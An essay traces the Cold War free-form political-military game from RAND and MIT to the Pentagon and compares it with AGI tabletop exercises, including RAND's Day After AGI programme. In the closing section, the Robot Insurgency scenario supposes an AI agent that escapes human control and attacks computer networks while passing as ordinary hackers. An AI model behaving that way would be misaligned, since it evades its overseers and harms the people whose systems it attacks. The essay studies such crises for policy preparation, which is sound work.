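# The Cold War political-military game format in AGI tabletop exercises

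## Where the free-form political-military game came from

A free-form political-military game is a role-playing exercise in which small teams act as governments in an invented international crisis. Each team reads a description of its situation, debates it and writes down in its own words what its government will do. With no rulebook to settle the results, the organisers work out what the combined moves would lead to and give the teams a new situation, repeating this for several rounds. Researchers in the United States developed the format in the 1950s to think through confrontations between nuclear powers. Several groups now run similar exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary.

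In September 1958, a group of senior scholars and officials spent three days at Endicott House, an MIT property near Boston, playing out an imaginary coup against the communist government of Poland. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, now runs an exercise set in the period around AGI, in which players take the roles of governments, an AI company and the AI itself.

Free-form games have much the same appeal for studying nuclear war and AGI crises. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war and nobody has lived through an AGI crisis, so there are no past cases to base trustworthy rules about outcomes on. People who know how governments behave can still argue about what governments would do in a crisis. In *On Free-Form Gaming*, Jones (1985) drew on some thirty years of such games at RAND, a research corporation in California that worked largely for the US Air Force,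 to say which problems suit them. The problem should involve a conflict between actors in several arenas at once, such as the political and the military, and the organisers should already know something about how the actors behave. An AGI crisis could easily meet the first two conditions, but it is much less clear whether anyone knows enough about how a very advanced AI would behave to play one.

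A *playing team* simulates the decision-makers of a government, company or other body. The *control group* writes the scenario, plays every actor that has no team and decides what the moves lead to, which is called *adjudication*. In a small exercise, a single facilitator may do all three. Teams deliberate in *move periods*, or turns. An *inject* is a new event or piece of information that the organisers introduce during play. *Game time* is the date in the scenario, and *real time* is the actual time during play. The *debrief* follows the game, and older texts call it the critique or post-mortem. *Tabletop exercise* is a wider term for any discussion-based exercise around a scenario, with or without opposing teams.

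### War games with the politics left out

Military war games are much older than political ones. *The Night Watchman* (Bessner, 2013), a biography of the German exile Hans Speier, traces the modern war game to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, where officers played by an elaborate rulebook. In the 1870s Prussian reformers proposed replacing the rules with a referee who would direct play. From then on armies had both "rigid" and "free" games. In both kinds the players commanded troops, and the games left out the diplomacy that comes before a war and continues during it.

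German officers were playing political-military games a generation before RAND. In 1929 Erich von Manstein, then a staff officer and later a field marshal, proposed adding a political side to a war game. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, dated the practice slightly later, to the early 1930s, and described large annual games that brought together the armed services, politicians, businessmen and arms manufacturers. One dealt with how to handle Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941, Japan's Institute for Total War Research ran a similar game about the coming attack on the United States, and the players anticipated some of the proposals American diplomats later made.

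Bessner found that Speier and the sociologist Herbert Goldhamer did not know about the German and Japanese games when they designed RAND's political game together, so Speier did not bring the idea with him when he left Germany in 1933. The timing of their sources is consistent with this. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) cites Manstein's memoirs, but those came out in 1958, two years after RAND had finished its own series.

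Bessner instead looks for the origin in a classroom. In the 1920s the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who taught Speier at Heidelberg, wanted students to learn democratic politics by reacting to current events as politicians would have to, in the middle of heated argument. Goldhamer also studied with Mannheim, in London in the 1930s. The parallel is striking, but Bessner's case for influence rests on the designers having known Mannheim and had similar aims, which is weaker evidence than an acknowledgment from them would be.

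### Two Cold War Games at RAND

Speier and Goldhamer were reacting to the work of their own colleagues at RAND. In the early 1950s RAND employed many mathematicians, physicists and economists, many of them taken with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. RAND's mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" in which a handful of players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with a rudimentary economy of five commodities. Emery (2021) reconstructed the game from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. The designers wanted fixed rules so that they could replay the game and test strategies with it. They accepted expert judgment in building the model but had no use for it during play; the mathematician Olaf Helmer compared the human player to an analogue computer that takes in stimuli and puts out decisions.

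The rules reduced even nuclear war to a small table of losses. When one undamaged country dropped a hydrogen bomb on another, the target lost half its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Players could look at one another's boards. In an early session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, playing a made-up Middle East, occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time before atomic war broke out.

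RAND's Social Science Division, which Speier headed, thought this was ridiculous. Its members objected that the model left out culture, psychology, history and most of what they considered politics. Helmer answered that the model was never meant to be realistic, at least in its details. The social scientists then made their own game and gave it the same name. Goldhamer set out the design in a 1954 paper, *Toward a Cold War Game*. Area specialists would play the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. They could try anything unless the referees ruled it implausible for their country. A separate group would play "Nature" and introduce events that no government had ordered, such as deaths, famines, riots and inventions.

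The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two, in early 1955, were short and served mainly to work out the procedure. The third ran for four weeks that summer, with a dozen staff members giving it about half their time. For the fourth, in April 1956, three senior Foreign Service officers joined the RAND specialists, and the players did almost nothing else for the month. Every other team had to do what it thought its government would do, but the American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best, even one that an actual administration would have rejected. This let the designers try out policies as well as predict them.

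Players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons. Emery attributes the contrast with the mathematicians' game to realism, arguing that players who had to act as responsible officials took their decisions more seriously than players who moved quantities around a board. One RAND participant, W. Phillips Davison, similarly recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. But the comparison is weak as an experiment because the two games had different players, rules and purposes, and there were only a few sessions of each. Emery allows that the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. Most teams in the social scientists' game also had instructions to behave as real governments would, at a time when no government had used a nuclear weapon for a decade,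 so the instructions may explain some of their restraint.

In Emery's account, two divisions disagreed about what a game was for. Bloomfield later wrote that RAND's experimenters abandoned numerical values early on because the numbers oversimplified the world, which makes it sound as if one team changed its mind. The disagreement continued after both games ended. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) were still weighing the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them against the complaint that players of a rigid game cannot explore any branch its designers left out.

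By the end of the decade, Goldhamer and Speier were recommending their technique for fairly modest purposes: education, trying out a strategy before it was used in the real world, and finding problems that deserved proper research. The technique was also expensive, and RAND's analysts eventually concluded that it kept them from their other work for too long.

### MIT: committees in place of characters

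The method reached MIT through people who had played it. Davison took leave from RAND to teach there and directed a political game, which interested Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who had worked at the State Department. In 1957 Paul Kecskemeti, a veteran of the RAND games, came to help Bloomfield design one. Their game, about a crisis in Poland, was played at Endicott House the following year and covered in three days what had taken RAND a month.

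The game had ten teams, some representing groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because the organisers expected the crisis to go to the United Nations. Play was continuous and the negotiators met face to face. Bloomfield remembered foreign ministers striding between foreign offices and holding more negotiations in an afternoon than John Foster Dulles, the well-travelled secretary of state, could have managed. Students at MIT played a Berlin crisis that consisted largely of interminable foreign ministers' meetings. Players learned a lot from acting these parts, but the acting took up much of the play.

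Bloomfield and the economist Thomas Schelling moved the format away from this. Schelling had worked on games at RAND, and his research centred on how each side in a conflict chooses based on what it expects from the other. Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where Schelling was by then based, helped plan MIT's second large game, POLEX II, in September 1960. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) lists the changes. Two playing teams, American and Soviet, replaced the ten. The teams had no direct contact and sent their moves in writing to the control group. Play stopped and started in fixed periods. The organisers cut minor moves as far as they could, to leave the large choices, and gave each team a military adviser so that the game could continue if fighting broke out.

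The teams now worked as committees. The American team was told to think of itself as a planning board that had been moved to a distant emergency site and was sending recommendations to the president. The organisers assigned only three jobs on each side in advance: chairman, military adviser and rapporteur. Players no longer had to be convincing as a particular foreign minister. Instead, each team of seven had to agree on an estimate of the situation and a course of action, write both down, and then deal with the other team's response. Bloomfield granted that the stopping and starting made the game somewhat less realistic. But it gave the organisers a clearer view of strategy, because they could follow how one side's decision shaped the other's next problem.

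Later practice followed the committee model. Jones, writing a quarter of a century afterwards, advised scenario writers to treat nations and organisations as the actors and to avoid building a problem around a particular leader, because players will never agree on how that leader would behave.

MIT's programme also grew large enough to spread the method elsewhere. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) counted nine exercises since 1958, with 148 senior participants. By then, 56 of the 130 people who had played in the first eight were in Washington.

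### Into the Pentagon

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a Joint War Games Agency in the Pentagon to improve communication between defence intellectuals, the chiefs, and the State and Defense Departments. The agency already existed when Henry Rowen, a former RAND researcher turned Defense Department aide, recommended the political game after POLEX II.

In September 1961, when the Soviet Union was demanding that Western forces leave Berlin, the agency ran two games on the crisis, the first at Camp David. Schelling wrote the scenario and directed both. The players included Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. Another player, Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen, briefed the president afterwards. In about five years, the technique had gone from a side project of RAND's least influential division to a game played by officials who were managing the actual crisis.

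After that, the format became routine. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* mentions senior or cabinet-level exercises held three or four times a year. SIGMA II, in July 1965, was a lower-level event in which officers ranked from lieutenant colonel to major general and their civilian counterparts completed three moves in a week.

### Who gets the credit, and what counts as descent

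Accounts of who invented the free-form game disagree. Jones states that Schelling developed it at RAND in the mid-1950s and that Jones played a small supporting part. Emery and Bessner begin with Speier, Goldhamer and the Social Science Division, and Bloomfield in 1961 called that division's pioneering work "invaluable". The documentary evidence supports the division, since Goldhamer's design dates from 1954 and Jones was recalling events from thirty years earlier. But the two accounts may describe somewhat different games. Jones says the new game was developed because existing war games had too little politics and earlier political games had too little military force. If those earlier political games were the Social Science Division's, which Jones does not say, then Schelling put armed forces back into an existing crisis game, and Jones remembered that later step as the game's invention.

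Such disputes are a reason for care with the AI exercises, where nobody has yet gone through the archives. The four cases to examine are RAND's Day After AGI exercises; Intelligence Rising, whose players explore a preset map of AI advances known as a technology tree; the AI Futures Project's exercise; and experiments in which language models act as players or organisers. Each resembles the Cold War game in some respects, but showing that one descends from it requires more definite evidence, such as a citation of the older work, staff who learned the method from earlier practitioners, or a statement by the designers that the Cold War game was their model.

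MIT's debt to RAND meets all three tests, but similarity alone does not establish that one game came from another. Harold Guetzkow and Richard Snyder at Northwestern University developed a game of international relations in 1957 that was similar enough to RAND's for historians to mention them together, but they did so independently. The MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* page describes a 2025 exercise, *Crisis 2030*, in which thirty people played three sets of governments and a team of private companies through an international crisis. Most of this resembles Bloomfield's format, but working at his university does not show that the designers took the format from him. Likewise, an AGI exercise's connection to RAND does not show that its format came from RAND's Cold War game.

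## How a Cold War crisis game was run, step by step

To judge how closely an AGI exercise resembles a Cold War game, readers need to know what the Cold War organisers did from hour to hour, and why. Jones wrote what amounts to a manual, and Bloomfield left a detailed report on POLEX II, the MIT game of September 1960. Jones wrote a quarter of a century after that game, so the MIT organisers were not following his rules, and at one point they did almost exactly what he later warned against.

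One cycle of the game begins when the teams receive a written situation and ends when the control group hands them the next one.

| | Jones's advice | POLEX II |
|---|---|---|
| Playing teams | two as standard, four at most | two |
| Players per team | from three or four to about 15 | seven |
| Cycles | three or four | four |
| Team's move period | three to four hours | from 2½ hours to most of a day |
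| Control group's period | three to four hours | from a long lunch to an afternoon and evening |
| Date of the scenario | six months to two years ahead | one year ahead |

Most of these figures depend on how much time the players can give. Four cycles of six to eight hours take 24 to 32 hours, and the people worth having are busy and usually volunteers. The POLEX II players told Bloomfield that three days, plus part of a fourth for the debrief, was the most people of their standing could give. Team size depends on how many people can take part in the debate, since some members of a team of twenty hardly contribute.

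Every extra team gives the control group more interactions to work out and another paper to write while all the players wait. Jones put the practical limit at four teams for a control group working by hand. MIT's first game had ten, but play was continuous, so the organisers did not have to stop it to write ten new situations. The Pentagon ran games close to the upper limits on size. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) covers a game on Vietnam that April in which three teams of about fifteen people each made only two moves in four days.

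### Writing the crisis

Each team starts with a scenario, which sets out the crisis and the events behind it as that team's government would know them. A fact book lists the forces, agencies and equipment that the team and its opponents control. Each team also gets instructions on how to ask for information and submit a move.

For POLEX II, a graduate student who knew the region spent five weeks writing background papers on treaties, the local government and army, and the state of the world on 14 September 1961, exactly a year after play began. A specialist just back from the area worked on the crisis for about a month. The players received everything except the crisis a week in advance. Bloomfield would have liked them to prepare strategic plans, but they were too busy, so the organisers surprised them with the crisis on the first morning.

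The crisis was a revolt against the pro-Western government of a poor country. The rebels wanted to end corruption and foreign interference, and their leader had asked the American ambassador for support without success. When fighting broke out, the Soviet Union immediately backed the rebels. The government called the revolt a Soviet conspiracy and asked Washington for help. Bloomfield did not name the country, but it was probably Iran. Barringer and Whaley later asked MIT's players questions based on the games' plots, and the second question described an armed revolt against the Shah. Its answer choices were the options the players had considered during the game: supporting the Shah, the rebels, or talks on a coalition.

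Jones recommended problems like this one, with at least two apparent solutions, preferably all with drawbacks and risks. The game wastes the experts' time if only one response is reasonable, or if the briefing papers steer the team towards the response the organisers have in mind.

The scenario's date has to be far enough ahead for the crisis to have developed, but near enough for the players' knowledge still to apply. The MIT survey gives some support for keeping the date near. Of the players who named unrealistic features, a fifth picked the scenario's assumptions or projections. Barringer and Whaley pointed out that no scenario can spell out everything that would differ in a radically changed world, so players fill the gaps with what they know of the present.

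Before the game, the control group tries to predict the teams' likely moves and prepares a response to each. It may also play a shortened game to find flaws in the scenario. Anyone involved in these preparations knows too much to join a playing team. The teams need people who know how the governments, forces and diplomacy in the scenario work. But Jones also wanted at least one novice on each team, especially when all the players came from one institution. Colleagues tend to accept the same solutions, and somebody has to question them.

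### The teams' turn

The game opens with a short joint meeting about procedure. The director does not describe the crisis aloud, because players who have heard a summary may skip the written scenario and because each team would learn too much about the other's position. The director tells each team whether it represents a government's top decision-makers or a group advising them. This makes little difference in practice, because the control group normally assumes that the government accepts the advice.

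Game time then stops while the teams deliberate. A team has only its own members to gather facts and work out options, while a real government has large staffs, so a running clock would rush the team for reasons that have little to do with the crisis. Both teams deliberate at the same time and submit their moves together, so neither has to wait for the other.

Nearly every team begins by asking for more information. The control group supplies it only if the real government would have had it by then. The team then assesses the situation and chooses a course of action, and its leader divides up the writing. The finished paper contains orders to the agencies the team controls and any messages to other governments or the public. A team can order an attack, but it cannot decide how efficiently its forces carry it out or who wins.

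The paper also contains contingent moves, which are instructions for what to do if a foreseen event occurs. The players do not know whether the control group will advance the date by minutes or by several days. They can often guess what the opponent might do in the interval, but without contingent moves they could not react to it.

Jones pleaded with players to avoid some tempting habits. One is "fighting the scenario", when teams given a crisis that is already under way object that they would never have let things get so bad. They may be right, but the objection uses up scarce time and, as in life, nobody can change the past, so players should save it for the debrief. Teams also hide their plans from the control group. This is understandable when the group's members are also playing foreign governments, but they cannot carry out a plan they do not understand. Players should also treat the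 crisis as real and not exploit the game's artificial features.

At POLEX II, the Soviet team wrote on red paper, the American team on blue and the control group on white. Every message passed through the two umpires who led the control group, and they could leak a secret when it was plausible to do so. The umpires normally held moves until the end of the period. But if a team decided an hour into the period to commit troops, they told the other side immediately, because the decision changed everything the other side was discussing.

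The contingency planning at POLEX II was poor. Bloomfield had hoped the umpires could make up for the lack of direct contact by picking from each team's plans and fitting them together. But neither team produced a detailed plan at the start, and they did not revise their plans regularly until the umpires asked them to near the end. Bloomfield blamed the organisers for not insisting on this.

Players may also have had a good reason to resist. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reports on three RAND games about crises in Europe, for which Jones had designed the procedures. In one, the Central Front Exercise, the players thought it unrealistic for the control group to hold them to their contingency plans for more than a short stretch of game time. A government in a crisis constantly receives new information and changes its plans.

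### The control group's turn

While the teams debate, a member of the control group sits in each room to learn what the players intend, since players writing in a hurry may cover their most important decision in a single sentence. The observer is not allowed to join in. If a player asks a question, the observer has to go back to the control room for the answer.

Once the teams have submitted their moves, the control group decides how each side's actions affect the other's and what every other country does. The result has to be plausible to the players, but it need not be the most likely one. Jones suggested drawing on possibilities the observers had heard the teams discuss, because players more readily accept an event they have already thought of.

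At MIT, the military advisers of the two teams and the control group settled the results of fighting by estimating together the position one day or three days into a war, without waiting for full data on the forces. The organisers had feared that officers would refuse to make rapid judgments on so little information, but they had no trouble doing so.

The control group then picks a new game date and writes each team a separate paper containing only what the team's government would probably know. This lets the teams misread each other, as governments do. Bloomfield considered the misunderstandings between teams among the most intriguing results of POLEX II, and one player was struck by how long a team could follow a strategy that its opponent did not understand.

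The control group has a lot of power at this point, and most of Jones's rules for it are restraints. It must carry out the moves a team orders for its forces, and it may not move those forces otherwise. It also may not skip past a moment when a team might have wanted to change course. Players who find that someone else has been making their decisions resent it and stop taking the problem seriously. The control group should drop its plan for the next crisis if the moves have spoiled it. It can also leave one team without a problem for a period and have that team forecast what its opponent will do.

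Jones also advised the control group not to settle uncertain outcomes by chance. Players of a conventional war game can calculate the odds of a battle and draw a random result, but many of the uncertainties in a political crisis have no calculable odds, and there are enough of them to make decisions hard without dice. A random result could also pull the game away from the problem the organisers want to study. For the same reason, Jones advised leaving out natural disasters and small accidents with enormous consequences. Goldhamer's original design had a whole group to introduce such events, so practice had become more restrained since 1954.

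The umpires at POLEX II were less restrained. They wanted to study the use of military force in a worsening diplomatic crisis, but both teams kept avoiding a confrontation. Between the third and fourth moves, the umpires jumped thirty days ahead and told both teams that their positions had eroded so badly that they had to consider sending troops. The game ended in hostilities. Some players thought the jump had helped, while others said that it made the game less realistic or that this crisis needed far more than thirty days.

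One umpire said the umpires had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it, and Bloomfield thought it might have developed by itself in a longer game. He also admitted that regular contingency plans from the teams, which the umpires did not get, would have helped them but left them much less room to push the teams to the brink of war. The players were inclined to stay out of a war for as long as they had a choice.

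The MIT survey supports this. Barringer and Whaley asked whether a revolt in Iran would be likely to bring direct intervention by both superpowers, as it had in the game. None of the eight respondents who had played that game said yes. The sample is small, but the complaint about control groups was widespread. Of the 74 people who answered a question about unrealistic features of the MIT games, 38 named the control group's steering, including its handling of time, far more than named any other feature.

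Control groups also steer games through the countries they play. In RAND's South Flank Exercise, the Soviet team learned that an important third country was wavering and told the control group that the Soviets were willing to accept the American terms. The control group then changed the third country's behaviour so that the crisis would continue. Averch and Lavin considered this legitimate when resources were limited, but acknowledged that it made the game less realistic. The players were trying to work out the intentions of a government whose decisions depended on whether the organisers wanted another move.

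The control group needs some organisation to do all this in three or four hours. Jones divided the work between a director, who handles the substance and approves every message, and a manager, who handles the schedule and records. At POLEX II the umpires, consultants and assistants sat around one table, and at times about ten people umpired together. Bloomfield recommended putting the umpires in a separate room and calling in the consultants when needed.

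### The debrief

Players are usually frustrated by the end of the last move, because they have had to decide without information they wanted and every solution has led to another problem. One of Jones's colleagues at RAND gave "therapy" as a reason for holding a debrief. In it, the director should tell the players candidly why the control group withheld information and why it ruled as it did.

The debrief is also where the group works out what it has learned, and Jones set an order for it. The director first briefly reviews the moves and the control group's rulings in order. The two team leaders then take turns explaining how they saw each situation and why they acted as they did. Next, the director says which real problems the game seems to have brought out and asks the teams for their views. A general discussion follows, partly to separate insights about the real problem from effects of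 the game itself. Complaints about the rules and suggestions for the next game come last.

MIT's practice was similar, with more attention to timing. After the 1958 game, Bloomfield compared leaving a role to waking from a vivid dream and concluded that players need time before they can discuss a game sensibly. POLEX II therefore ended on a Friday, with the debrief on Saturday morning. He also wanted each team to write down its goals and expectations before play, so that they could be compared at the debrief with what had happened.

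The players wanted the debrief to last longer than the three hours or so they had. Many also wanted each team to meet alone first and read the secret messages it had missed, so that it could bring organised questions to the joint session. Bloomfield liked the idea but worried that the team meetings might smooth over disagreements before anyone else had heard them. He thought the debrief's two purposes, letting people recover from the game and analysing it, competed with each other.

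### Variants

Most variants save time or people. A game with a single playing team needs half as many players, but the control group has to play the opponent as well as judge the results, so the players can easily feel that the referee is on the other side. Jones would use this version only when the main difficulty lies within one government.

A game with a single move is even cheaper to run, but players may choose differently when they know they won't face the results. Organisers can reduce this problem by explaining each option's later risks and penalties in advance.

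Alternating moves let each team respond directly to the other's last move. Jones considered this "ping-pong" schedule wasteful, because one team is always waiting and the control group has to write new papers after every move. The waste seems to depend on where the players are, judging by the South Flank Exercise. That exercise ran for two weeks with the teams meeting on alternate mornings, which gave players time in between for research and consultation. Averch and Lavin found its procedures the most satisfying of the three. Such a schedule would be harder to arrange for officials who had travelled to a country house for three days.

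Some crises depend on timing, so the organisers may want the game clock to run while the teams deliberate. Jones was wary of this because players without a real government's staff may make hasty or even frivolous decisions. If the clock must run, the problem has to be narrow and the briefing complete.

Another way to save time is to let the playing teams help decide what happens next. RAND's North Flank Exercise partly did this by having the two teams explain their plans to each other in a joint seminar before the control group ruled. Averch and Lavin listed this among the game's serious defects, because seeing the other side's thinking affected the secret planning that followed. Jones ruled out shared adjudication wherever misperception is part of the problem. A computer model of combat can also speed up the control group's work, but if the model itself covers the question being studied,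 Jones thought one could just run the model without a game.

An advisory subteam plays an agency, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and advises the team that plays the government. Jones found that these subteams quickly developed the biases of the agencies they represented, even when all of them received identical information. The standard game lacks this effect. Subteams also make more work for the control group, which has to write realistic papers for each one without steering its advice. They count towards the limit of four.

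Subteams can also lose touch with each other. In the South Flank Exercise, the American team had a political and a military section. The military section knew only what the control group and the political section told it about its opponent, while the political section could not get military information quickly enough. In *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1965) found that differences in responsibilities and perceptions led to actions that did not match the leaders' decisions. Real governments have the same trouble, so this may be a reason to use subteams, though the organisers' restrictions on communication caused some of it, and how much is hard to tell.

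### Limits in crisis play

The standard format handles negotiation poorly. Teams can move only three or four times, an offer written in one period reaches the other side at a later game date, and two offers may cross on the way. Jones usually had a team state the most it hoped for and the least it would accept, and the control group then ruled on whether it succeeded. Or one negotiator from each team could step out of role and help write an account of how the talks had ended. Both negotiators then had to join the control group, because they knew too much to return to their teams.

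The RAND games suggest that limiting diplomacy in a game distorts the rest of the crisis. The two sides could communicate only through formal notes and a "hot line", both screened by the control group. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and there were no unofficial agents whose words a government could disown. Averch and Lavin reported that teams tended to read a diplomatic note as weakness unless a military move came with it. Attempts to calm the crisis also looked weak, so the restrictions contributed to escalation. The setting contributed too, since all three crises took place in Europe, where both superpowers had a great deal of prestige at stake. If a game's players had few ways to talk, its escalation is poor evidence of what governments would do.

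A handful of people also cannot reproduce the work of a large bureaucracy. Jones warned against using the format to test staff procedures or to estimate how long real organisations would take to give advice. The control group could not send the players all the messages and noise that reach a government in a crisis, and the players could not cope with them if it did. Averch and Lavin noted that nobody in a game resists, undercuts or diverts an order, whereas real officials sometimes do so even when the order comes from a president. *A Design for War Prevention Games* (Kahan, Jones and Darilek, 1985), published in the same year as the manual, proposed a more technologically advanced design that used new gaming and data-management software.

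Jones advised against building a scenario around a particular leader, but he allowed players to consider leaders' personalities in their own moves. A scenario could also use a leader's name to label a state, as in "Cuba under Castro".

The advice follows from his requirement that the actors be somewhat predictable. If nobody knows how an actor behaves, the players have no basis for their moves and the control group cannot tell a plausible result from an implausible one. He wrote that a game without knowledgeable players is at best a training exercise and at worst useless.

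The Soviet teams in the RAND games had this problem to some degree. The American teams argued at length about whether to escalate gradually or in sudden jumps, but the Soviet teams rarely argued about doctrine and mostly answered each American move with a similar one. Averch and Lavin thought this was partly because the scenarios gave the Soviet side a simpler position, and partly because the players could not reproduce the values and interests of Soviet leaders. They suggested using specialists on the Soviet Union in future games. The Soviet teams matched American moves more often than the Soviet government had in past crises, which pushed the American teams towards larger and larger steps.

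## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's AGI exercises, 10 to 16 players sit together as advisers to the American president, and the organisers present them with a crisis in two stages. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI, so the exercises have no equivalent of the Soviet team in Cold War games.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who designed the exercises, wrote in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that they drew inspiration from RAND's "Day After" methodology. They referred readers to David Mussington's chapter in Johnson, Libicki and Treverton's *New challenges, new tools for defense decisionmaking* (2003). The methodology dates from the early 1990s, and its designers had considered a game with opposing teams but decided against it.

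### Why RAND dropped the opposing team

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Air Force had to think about a world in which more countries might have nuclear weapons. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to learn what people who worked on defence policy in Washington thought the United States should do about it. Reading the literature would have told them only about the few who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire because they could not draw a random sample, the answers would depend on the wording, and percentages would make the results look more precise than they were.

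They also considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. Players would have had to test their ideas against a concrete situation and against each other. But each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare different groups' strategies. Running the games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

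The Cold War format has both problems. If two other teams had played through the revolt in POLEX II, they could easily have ended up discussing something else, and the umpiring alone could take about ten people.

RAND gave every group the same events. Each group of six to 12 people acted as advisers preparing for a meeting between the president and the National Security Council, the body that coordinates American foreign and defence policy. They worked through three steps and wrote the president a memo at each. In the first, "the day of", an event had just upset the nuclear status quo. In the second, "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The players then went back months or years to "the day before" and asked which policies, adopted at that point, could prevent such a crisis or soften its effects.

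The step back in time lets players raise the complaint that Jones called "fighting the scenario", since a third of the steps are about how things got so bad. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a gaming blog post, compares this step to psychologist Gary Klein's "pre-mortem", in which people who have made a plan imagine it has ended in disaster and write down what went wrong.

The 239 participants included military officers, congressional staff, journalists and 39 people from RAND. The four scenarios were the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. The players mostly wanted to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw larger American interests at stake, the dominant view favoured military action,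 with a strong preference for conventional weapons. Some players became interested in "virtual abolition", under which the major powers would give up all but a handful of their nuclear weapons.

Millot and colleagues did not claim that these results carried statistical weight, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. The format is suited to identifying such views, but the Air Force could not have learned from it how a hostile regional power would respond to an American build-up of conventional weapons, because nobody played that power.

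RAND soon used the method to study attacks on computer networks. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) described an exercise in which such attacks took place during a conflict between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia. They ran it six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. They thought the method had particular advantages for a subject this new and technical, since policymakers had to learn the basics before they could discuss strategy.

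The players in 1995 worried that they might not know who was attacking. The United States had no adequate way to tell a strategic attack on its networks from espionage or an accident, and the attacker could be a state, a small group or one person. Thirty years later, the players of Robot Insurgency had much the same trouble identifying the attacker.

Schelling would not have called these exercises games. His definition, quoted in the gaming blog, requires at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. He thought separate sides could produce misunderstanding, bargaining, bluff and intimidation that a single team could not. RAND's 1993 report used the word a little more loosely. Its preface recommended the study to readers interested in political-military gaming, but its text listed gaming among the methods the researchers had rejected.

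The AGI exercises come from the Day After method, whose designers knew about two-sided games. It is less clear whether the designers took anything from the Cold War games. A small group advising the president in a staged crisis looks much like the American team at POLEX II, but Millot and colleagues compared their groups to meetings of real officials, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

### Two hours in the Situation Room

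RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence runs the AGI exercises through a programme called Infinite Potential. The centre expects the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI could be very large but are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. The exercises are meant to show what to prepare, so Smith and colleagues wanted to know what information players would seek in a crisis, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which "playbooks", or response plans, should already have been written.

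Players usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests and responsibilities of an office but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. This is close to Jones's advice about leaders. In some other groups, players have no official roles and draw on their own experience.

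In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports, public information about the crisis, and possible courses of action that the scenario presents as their staffs' work. An expert briefs them and answers questions, and the facilitator leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to review their first responses. In some runs they also do the *backcasting* that formed the third step of the 1993 exercises, asking what could have been done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

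Jones's rule against describing the crisis aloud has little point here, because no other team can overhear and players who have not prepared need someone to tell them what is happening.

The prepared options are harder to defend. The 1993 groups also met as advisers, but they had to develop policy responses and put them in a memo. In a 1973 paper on scenario design, RAND researcher Peter deLeon warned that a menu of options can discourage teams from inventing their own, and that a designer may unconsciously make some options more attractive than others. Real principals do work from options their staffs have written, and two hours is not long enough to invent many, but what the players present as their own recommendation may have come from RAND.

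The exercise is designed to be easy to repeat. It takes two hours, requires no preparation, and can be run with ten players. Smith and colleagues wanted many different kinds of people to play, because AGI could affect so many areas that no one can say in advance whose experience will matter.

In October 2025 Girven, who works on the programme at RAND, counted 52 runs of the exercises over the previous year, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 player hours. By Jones's figures, a Cold War game for two teams of seven takes 24 to 32 hours, or 336 to 448 player hours. RAND's 52 runs therefore took about as many player hours as three or four of the older games. On its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, but does not break the number down by scenario.

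The shorter format gives each player less time to think. In a group of 13, two hours allows each person about nine minutes to speak, and the expert's two briefings reduce that further. A POLEX II team could spend most of a day on a single move.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Its researchers wanted to study the risk of large cyberattacks that use AI together with the risk of humans losing control of a powerful AI system. They reasoned that an AI agent outside anyone's control would act through computer networks, at least at first, so its targets might see what looked like any other cyberattack.

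The four groups differed a great deal.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

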